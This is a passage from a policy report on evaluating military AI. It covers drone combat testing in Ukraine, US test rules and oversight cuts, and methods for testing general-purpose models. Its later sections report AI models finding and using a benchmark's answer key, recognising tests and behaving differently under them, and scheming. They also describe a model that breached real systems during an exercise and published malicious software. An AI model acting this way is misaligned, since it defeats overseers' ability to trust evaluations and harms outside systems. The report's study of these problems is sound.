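Supporters of testing in Ukraine can argue that every other method in this history left out some conditions of combat. Model landscapes had painted clutter, the MSTAR vehicles stood on flat grass, and test ranges lack an enemy trying to defeat the software. Combat includes real jamming, smoke, camouflage and tired operators. Testing in Ukraine is also fast. An official at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, said in August 2025 that foreign companies do not have to wait months for permits and that they get expert feedback almost at once (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*). The HX-2 supports the case for testing in combat, because use at the front exposed problems that tests at two ranges had not.

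Combat is very good at revealing that something is wrong but much worse at measuring how often, because an attack drone destroys itself and the link often fails just as the software takes over. Ukraine tracks hundreds of thousands of confirmed hits, according to DroneXL (2026), but many failures leave no picture. If a unit launches 100 drones and confirms 40 hits and 20 misses, the other 40 outcomes are unknown, and the true hit rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Leaving out the unknown cases would give 67%, which is too high if drones that vanish have usually missed.

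Even video of an explosion may mislead analysts, because both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and nobody can inspect the wreck behind enemy lines. If analysts record a destroyed decoy as a tank, the error enters the statistics, and the next training set contains a wrong label.

The enemy also changes the conditions in which the software has to work. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields, Russia painted its aircraft differently and put tyres on them, apparently to confuse recognition software. A hit rate measured before that change is a poor predictor of performance in the months after it. Frequent software updates can restore performance, but a better score may then be due to either the new software or a further change in conditions.

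The most serious gap in the published figures is that they count enemy targets the software found or hit, but not civilians or civilian vehicles it mistook for targets. Such mistakes are a real risk. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans, as well as tanks, among the types that one Ukrainian recognizer, ZIR, can identify. A separate class for civilian cars could help an operator avoid them or find soldiers riding in them, but the software cannot tell who is inside. During terminal guidance, a tracker may also jump from the chosen truck to a passing car, and if this happens after the link fails, the crew may never find out. Small Wars Journal points out that drones that work without a link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny.

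### Records that would answer the objections

Better records could fix much of this without slowing down most missions:

- *A register of launches.* Before take-off, the crew enters the drone, the software version, the weather and the intended target. Every entry later gets an outcome, and "unknown" is one of the options, so that lost drones stay in the denominator.
- *A picture of the lock.* While the link still works, the drone sends back the image, the box and any label at the moment the software takes over. This shows what it was aiming at even if nothing else survives.
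- *A random sample of filmed strikes.* Commanders pick some launches in advance and send a second drone to film the strike and its aftermath. Analysts who have not seen the software's label then judge what the object was.
- *Scores by month and software version.* These show when the enemy has adapted and whether an update helped.
- *A count of civilian objects marked as targets.* Labellers mark civilians and their vehicles in reconnaissance video, and testers run each new version on it before release. Investigators also compare reports of civilian deaths with the register.

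The filmed sample would take the most resources, because it diverts drones and crews from other work, but it need not be large. Filming 200 randomly chosen launches, each with a clear outcome, would give the army the hit rate to within about 7 percentage points, and 200 is few compared with the thousands of FPV drones the two sides use each day. Drones that keep radio silence could not send a picture of the lock, so they would need to make up a larger share of the filmed launches.

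Testers can measure the last item, how often a recognizer marks a family car as a military vehicle, without combat. They can use recorded video or a test range, where a mistake harms nobody. Ukraine already has the video, but labellers who have concentrated on enemy equipment may still have to go back and mark the cars.

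## Current rules and capacity for testing military AI

Ukraine's defence ministry recommended drones for purchase after two hits in three attempts. American rules require much more before a weapon with recognition software enters service. But most of these rules are Pentagon policy rather than law, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has had a board that can waive it. The office that oversees the most important tests has also lost more than half of its civilian posts.

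### What is in force

The firmest rule is a federal law that requires a major weapon program to complete an operational test in realistic conditions before full production, and bars the contractor's employees from running the test. Congress created the operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. DOT&E approves the test plan and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

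The main policy on recognizers that guide weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and weapons that attack targets an operator has chosen. Both kinds need realistic developmental and operational tests. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding.

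The directive in force appears to be the January 2023 version, the latest update listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed by President Trump on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also puts the directive on a fixed schedule of yearly reviews for the first time.

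Other documents give more detail but have less force. In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems for the programs it oversees. That same year, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, published a framework for testing AI models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers methods for finding faults during design, and describes itself as "not a directive". Any of these could soon change, because the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all AI guidance into line with it.

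Software that only advises people can fall outside these rules. The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems. A platform like the one that helped choose targets in Iran is neither a weapon nor a vehicle, so CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Many of the recognizers tested since the 1980s, including SAIP, were also decision aids, and they needed testing as much as missile seekers did.

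### Five practices from the record

The table compares the law, the directive and the guidebook with five practices that would have exposed, or did expose, faults in earlier recognizers.

| Practice | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|
| An evaluator independent of the developer | The law requires one for operational tests of major programs. The guidebook recommends one for developmental tests. |
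| Test data that the developer cannot see | The law and the directive omit this. |
| Coverage of stated operating conditions | The law and the directive require realistic conditions, but no list of them. The guidebook recommends formal test design. |
| Tests with objects outside the target list | The law and the directive omit this. The guidebook recommends related methods. |
| Re-testing after a change | The directive requires this. |

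Independent evaluation has the best legal protection, but mainly for large programs. Many newer weapons go through the *middle tier of acquisition*, a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases. DOT&E is allowed to oversee these programs, but the law does not explicitly require it to. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more.

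The 2002 problem-set guidelines sequestered one portion of the images for the government, but the Pentagon's current directive has no rule on who may see the test data. Each program therefore has to settle this in its plans and contracts. A nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the test data that DOT&E uses. When the Pentagon stopped the contractor's work in 2025, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

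The directive requires evidence that a weapon will work in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts, which is a broader requirement than the usual MSTAR test covers. But a program could arguably meet it with a single average score over a good mix of conditions, without reporting a score for each. The guidebook's "scientific test and analysis techniques" would help here, since they include the kind of planned combinations of conditions that Higdon recommended in 2001. The guidebook also recommends *assurance cases*, written arguments that connect each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

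Confusers get the least explicit treatment. The directive aims to minimize "unintended engagements", attacks on people or objects the commander did not intend to hit. One tester could reasonably read this as calling for trials with civilian trucks and friendly vehicles, but another could test only with enemy tanks and empty fields. SAIP's classifier, which had trouble with Humvees, would have looked good in the second test. The guidebook's chapters on adversarial testing and on automatic searches for outliers describe ways to look for such errors.

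As written, the rule on re-testing is the strongest of the five. After the initial operational test, any change to a weapon requires testers to check again that its critical safety features still work. These checks include a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests to see whether an update has broken something. Testers also look for new operating states, such as a new way for the weapon to switch from searching to attacking. Looking for new states suits software in which programmers have written out every rule. A retrained neural network may have the same operating states and still confuse different vehicles, so its earlier recognition tests also need to be repeated. The directive leaves the amount of further testing largely to judgement.

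### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It too is policy rather than law, but it applies to all the ministry's uses of AI. It therefore covers decision aids as well as weapons, which avoids the gap between the two in American rules. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer who answers for its responsible use of AI, and projects must assess ethical risks and plan testing over a system's whole life.

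NATO mostly leaves testing to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy included the principle that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. This is close to the idea that a score is valid only for the conditions in the test. The revised strategy of 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. The network could help with data, because no single member has images of every vehicle in every climate, but members would have to agree to share images that they normally classify.

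### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 were filled. The office has since regained some posts, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows where:

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
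|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval and land warfare | 48 | 14 | 19 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because it leaves out units that the office abolished. Military Times reports that one abolished unit handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The cyber team has almost recovered its former size, but the air, naval and land teams, which would oversee most weapons with recognizers, still have only two fifths of their former posts.

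The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost four. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They named electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that drones face in Ukraine, as one of the gaps in expertise.

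The public can also see less of the office's work. In a letter the U.S. Senate (2026) published in August, members of the armed services committees complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports contain the last public assessment of Comanche's target detector and most of what is known about the Navy's mine-hunting sensors. Copies survive elsewhere, but future evaluations of military AI may be harder to find, if the office publishes them at all.

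### Thirty days for a new model

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that treats delay as the main danger. It calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and security approvals. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute.

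The law requires an operational test of a major weapon program, so the board cannot cancel it. The board could apparently waive DOT&E's manual and parts of Directive 3000.09, including the rule on re-testing. Weapons on the middle-tier route are more exposed to such waivers, since more of their testing depends on policy. The strategy does not state how the board should weigh a test against a delay, or require it to publish its waivers.

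The strategy also orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The strategy does not mention error rates, though "mission impact" could include them. A project that reports only deployment speed and use could look successful even with a poor recognizer, because people may use a tool heavily before they learn how often it is wrong.

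NSPM-11 puts more weight on assurance. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. MSTAR's evaluators tried to measure something similar in the 1990s. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also called for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

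### The argument over speed

The Pentagon argues that military AI is a race. Rivals are fielding their own systems, and the Pentagon concludes in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models also improve so quickly that a long test can leave troops with a worse tool. If a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, each month of delay leads to avoidable errors. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers to testing and contracting as operational risks.

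The strategy still provides for evidence, by having operators try new software in the field, report problems within days and receive updates quickly. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review found that the test office did redundant work not required by law. Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, and in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the staff cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

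Critics answer that the Pentagon has removed checks faster than it has built the means to replace them. GAO warned that a smaller staff will miss problems, so weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former senior officials accept that the cut could speed up fielding but fear the loss of independent oversight. Senator Ruben Gallego warned of friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases and airspace, which would give enemies a reason to cause accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

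Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed. But they argue that fielding AI quickly without evaluating it defeats the purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has established where it fails, and then work around it. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The lawmakers point out in their letter that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts to DOT&E. It had also missed a 60-day deadline from Congress to report on their effects.

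Both sides overstate parts of their case. Kane and Chaudhry blame NSPM-11 for the 30-day goal, which appears only in the January strategy. They also write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, although it assigns the standard test methods to named officials. GAO's audit found a higher risk of hidden faults but, as Military Times stresses, no confirmed case of a weapon that reached troops with one. A year is a short time for such a case to come to light, and fewer testers are looking for one. The Pentagon has published no comparison of error rates to show that faster fielding has made its AI more accurate or its troops safer.

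The history of recognizers gives some support to both. Slow testing did not produce clear answers about Comanche or the Navy's mine-hunting laser, and only combat exposed the HX-2 drone's faults. But users seldom learn of missed targets, and their feedback comes too late for anyone a weapon has hit by mistake. Patriot's testers had found the misclassification fault before the 2003 war, but the Army had not fixed it. Such a fault is harder to ignore when an office can report it directly to Congress.

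Thirty days is also long enough for some useful tests. If the government already holds a sequestered set of images that is sorted by terrain, season and viewing angle and includes many confusers, it can score a new model in hours. It can then compare the new model's scores with the old model's and keep the old one for any condition in which the new one does worse. Trials with real users take longer, and the Pentagon could limit the new model to low-risk work until those trials finish. Most of the effort would go into building the test set beforehand, which NSPM-11's standard methods and test range could support.

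### What Congress has done

Congress has opposed the staffing cuts. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. In its next budget request, the administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

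The same article describes the draft of the fiscal 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, putting it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority, and would set criteria for testing. DOT&E would have a new duty to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, while its funding falls. The draft supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

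Two of its other provisions address problems that earlier investigators ran into. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such a record could show what the software displayed before the strike on the Minab school. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A warning about false missile tracks never reached Patriot units in Kuwait. The repository could spread such warnings if units report to it promptly and other units read it.

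Separate bill text from the U.S. Congress would require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, and to state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon is also organizing a new command for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the command's planners had received deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed it.

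### Two advisory reports and the response

Two expert panels had called for changes before the cuts. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee found that the Air Force was still at an early stage and lacked standard methods for testing AI. The committee recommended putting one senior leader in charge of AI testing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) covered testing across the Pentagon. The board objected that testing was tied to the purchase of a weapon and so largely stopped once the weapon entered service. Much of what people learn about a system's performance comes after that point. The board wanted continuous testing, closer links between tests and training, and test methods for AI that develop alongside the technology. It also called for better test facilities, more use of digital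 models and a trained workforce. Its task was partly to make testing faster, so its advice supports both the Pentagon's complaint about slow procedures and the critics' complaint about capacity.

The 2025 guidebook follows some of this advice, with chapters on continuous testing and on testing after the military has accepted a system. Binding policy has changed less. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for revising the Pentagon's test policies, such as involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds and getting regular input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

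The Defense Science Board had wanted a trained workforce across the Pentagon, but the workforce at DOT&E has shrunk. The standard methods that NSPM-11 ordered could fill part of the gap the National Academies found. Under the memorandum, White House officials will review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate", so outside experts may not be able to check whether they include sequestered data, confusers or scores for each operating condition.

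## How far the record applies to general-purpose AI models

Most of the systems in this history had one task, such as finding vehicles or mines, and testers could rarely run enough trials even for that. General-purpose models can attempt almost any task that a user describes in words, and US forces now use them to sort detections and help plan strikes.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any error rate for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

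(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of 300 trials without an error supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. The 59 detections in a row that Harley and colleagues calculated in 1968 come from the same formula, with an error rate limit of 5%.

The claim covers only the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose performance depends on five variables, such as terrain, weather, viewing angle, sensor mode and the target's fittings, and each has four settings. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would take about 307,000 trials. Testers could instead run only 300 trials, spread at random over all the combinations, but they would have a 75% chance of missing any particular one. If all the combinations were equally common, a recognizer that failed every time in ten of them and never in the others would have an average error rate just under 1%.

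Evaluators can cut the number of real trials, but each method replaces trials with an assumption.

| Method | Trials in this example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment: 16 combinations, chosen so that any two settings of different variables occur together once | 4,800 | Conditions have little joint effect beyond their separate ones |
| Limits on use: two permitted settings for each variable, which makes 32 combinations | 9,600 | Users notice when conditions go outside the limits, and then stop |
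| Simulation: every combination by computer, and a sample of them for real | 307,000 simulated, plus the real sample | Simulated errors match real ones, even where nobody has compared them |

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that testers have to measure how simulated results differ from real ones before combining the two. The Army's synthetic infrared images illustrate why, since they gave the right detection rates but the wrong false alarm rates.

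Limits on use can be loosened over time. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating hard-to-test systems like junior doctors. The military would first certify a system's least risky capability for use under supervision. During that work, the system would also record what it would have done with riskier capabilities, and testers would use those records to decide what to allow next. This would let them assess the riskier capabilities in realistic conditions at low cost. But the system would not act on the recorded decisions, so the records cannot show how it would have handled the situations its actions would have created.

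Porter and colleagues also warn that testers cannot draw conclusions about how a black box will perform in untested conditions. Extending results from 16 tested combinations to 1,024 requires some understanding of how the system makes decisions, and nobody fully understands how a large neural network makes them. The trials must also be independent. Asking a language model the same question 300 times tests it on only one question, much as the 255 pictures of a T-72 with fuel drums tested SAIP on only one tank.

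### An old benchmark for a new kind of model

In May 2026 Ramirez, Overman and colleagues used the MSTAR radar images to train a *vision-language model*, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text (*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*). They started with LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with more than 7 billion parameters, added about 4 million new parameters, and trained only those. Given a radar image, the model wrote the name of the vehicle, and its best version was right 98% of the time.

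The test was close to the usual 17°/15° split, but it used 11 types of object, and the training and test sets contained the same single example of each type. The 98% was the highest score among five saved versions, which scored between 93% and 98%. Ramirez and colleagues picked the best version by its score on the test images, and they caution that a choice made this way often does not carry over to new data. In a second experiment they avoided this problem by scoring only the final version from each of three training runs, and still averaged 97.7%.

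An ordinary classifier can only choose from its list of labels, but this model built its answers from fragments of words and sometimes invented vehicles, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28". Ramirez and colleagues counted these names as "unknown". In use, however, an analyst who sees "unknown" will look again, while one who sees "D-72" may take it for a real type.

The most common errors involved the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, the only two vehicles whose image files the researchers had produced themselves with a conversion tool. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognize the tool's compression or something else about that collection, which would be similar to the background shortcuts in earlier MSTAR work.

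In the second experiment, the model learned to write captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". When the researchers then asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it nearly always replied with a caption. Training had in effect turned a general-purpose model into a recognizer with a fixed list of vehicles. MSTAR is a reasonable first test for such a recognizer, but the score doesn't measure how well the model answers open-ended questions, which are the main reason to use a general-purpose model. A more useful test would include vehicles outside the list and put each question in several wordings.

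### Tasks without a list or an answer key

Kane and Chaudhry argue that general-purpose models need new test systems. They say the Pentagon's older AI does one task and stays fixed, while generative models "do many tasks and change constantly".

They are right about the range of tasks. Nobody can list everything that officers may ask a language model, so no test can support a claim that the model is reliable in general. Testers have to adapt ATR practice by choosing one use, such as summarizing a day's vehicle detections, and listing its operating conditions, which now have to include the wording of the request. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites British government research in which a measure of flattery differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. Testing each combination in the earlier example with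 four wordings would raise the total from 1,024 to 4,096.

Confuser tests carry over well to general-purpose models. Kane and Chaudhry report that on HalluLens, a benchmark for made-up facts, leading models invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. They do not name the models, and current ones may do much better. The test is like showing a recognizer a bulldozer, since the right response in both cases is "unknown".

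Advice is harder to score, because a plan has no ground truth like the known position of a parked tank. Testers can check parts of it, such as distances, fuel and coordinates. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Donovan, a generative planning tool, was weak in calculation and in reasoning about geography. They propose war games as a stress test, which would test the plan as a whole. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60%, testers would need almost 400 games with the tool and as many without it. The result would also depend on how realistic the games were. ATR practice needs adapting here too, but the problem is not wholly new, because testing SAIP also required comparing people working with and without the software.

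ATR testers already had to deal with frequent new versions. The Navy retrains its mine recognizers, and Ukrainian companies update drone software to keep up with the enemy, so Kane and Chaudhry are only partly right to describe older AI as fixed. What is new with language models is that a commercial supplier decides when the model changes and by how much. Testers can still run a stored test on every version. If the test has 4,800 trials and a person takes five minutes to grade each, one round takes 400 hours. Ten graders could finish in a week, well within the Pentagon's 30-day goal for adopting new models. If eight suppliers each released a version every three months, testing them all for a single use would take about seven graders working full-time all year.

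Undisclosed training data are a more serious problem. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model has learned from, so testers cannot tell which conditions are extended for it and cannot apply MSTAR's distinction between accuracy and robustness. Ramirez and colleagues changed their vehicle names to Wikipedia's spelling because such models commonly train on Wikipedia. Government testers have faced a milder version of this problem before. Seif and colleagues note that these testers often have no access to a contractor's data, and Porter and colleagues report that trade secrecy claims had already turned several systems into black boxes.

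Newly collected images and questions that the military has never released would do part of what sequestered data once did. Testers now have to keep the answers from the model as well as from its developer. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a web research test in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

### Models that recognize a test

A radar classifier processes an image the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The text given to a language model may contain signs of a test, and those signs can change the model's output.

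*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. It used 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. All the models tended to judge sessions written by Claude as ordinary use, so part of a model's score depended on whether Claude had written the examples, and the researchers had to correct for this.

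Models' answers seldom show that they have recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between tests and ordinary requests. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognized the test. Testers therefore cannot treat the absence of such signs as evidence that a model has not recognized a test.

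The evidence on whether AI models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning decreased it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Both findings may hold, since a model can recognize a test without acting on it. None of this work used military targeting tasks.

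If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, more trials will not reveal it. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test and never in real use, and the other behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% when tests and real use are weighted equally. In another of their examples, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, below the permitted limit of 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

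Testers can make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. They could still pick out the tasks designed to offer a chance of sabotage, because those are unlike models' normal work. Souly and colleagues point out that this would matter less if the same tasks also came up in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there. A model that ranks targets every day might meet that condition, but one that the military keeps for emergencies would not.

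A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company had not anticipated this behaviour in its tests before release. A military model used in both exercises and operations could mistake an operation for an exercise.

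ATR practice assumes that a system treats a test like any other input, so it fails for general-purpose models that do not. Testers can remove background such as grass from a radar image, but they cannot change the fact that the model is being tested. The problem is probably small for a model that only labels radar chips, since a test chip looks like a real one, and larger for a model that plans or acts. The most useful precedent is Maven's early trials, which ran the software alongside real operations. Testers could do the same with a language model and compare its performance on live work with its scores on matching test tasks. They would need ground truth for the live work, which often arrives late or never.

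### Whether the test systems have to be new

Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to compare the models with human analysts on classified operational data and to repeat the tests for each new version. The centres would also attack the models with misleading inputs and measure how carefully operators check the output at wartime speed.

Much of this has precedents. Fort Belvoir tested recognizers on images withheld from developers, and Walters gave the same images to people and software. The problem sets of 2002 were designed for repeated use. Kane and Chaudhry suggest Lincoln Laboratory, which led the work on SAIP's recognizer, as one of the hosts. The record therefore supports a strong reply to Kane and Chaudhry, which is that for many uses the Pentagon mainly needs to staff and pay for a kind of testing it already knows how to do.

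Besides Patriot, they cite Lavender as a warning. According to +972 Magazine, this Israeli system marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Neither system was generative, so excessive trust in software predates generative models, though fluent text may well make it worse.

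*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in how the government evaluates general-purpose AI models. It argues that these models must meet established risk thresholds, like any other safety-critical system.

The reply is convincing for a model that names vehicles in images but less so for one that gives planning advice. It does not work for test recognition, which is also missing from Kane and Chaudhry's list and needs new methods in addition to the old ones.

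### Joining partial evidence in an assurance case

No single test covers all of this, so evaluators have to combine several incomplete ones. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, proposes combining them in an assurance case, the kind of written argument that the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook also recommends. The argument's main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and collect evidence for each, and reviewers accept or reject the resulting case.

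The method is meant to catch faults that no single office checks for. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanics while a security team checks its software for the usual weaknesses, and both may miss that an altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

A case for a vision-language model that suggests vehicle types to analysts might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
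|---|---|---|
| The model names listed vehicles correctly in permitted conditions | Sequestered images, scored by condition | Untested combinations |
| It reports other vehicles as unknown | Images of confusers | The choice of confusers |
| Analysts catch most of its errors | Trials with some deliberately wrong suggestions | Analysts may be more careful in a trial |
| It performs in use as it did in tests | Runs alongside real work | Little ground truth |
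| The version in use is the one that testers examined | Supplier's records and spot checks | Reliance on the supplier |

Even with good evidence for each claim, reviewers can have considerable doubt that all of them are true. If they are 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, they can be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

The wording of a claim also matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that if a model behaves differently in tests, a claim that it *can* do something still holds. A claim about how *often* it does something is weaker, and a claim that it seldom does something harmful may be false.

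Developers can contribute evidence without releasing their data. Seif and colleagues suggest sharing summaries, such as a map of where in the image a detector makes errors. In their example, most errors were near the edges of the frame, so an operator could compensate by keeping the target near the centre.

Kapusta and colleagues require a new assessment after any major change and name retraining as a common kind of change. But their framework sets no minimum level of performance and lets each program choose who reviews the case. A program could therefore pick lenient reviewers and get approval for a case that rests mostly on the supplier's own benchmarks.
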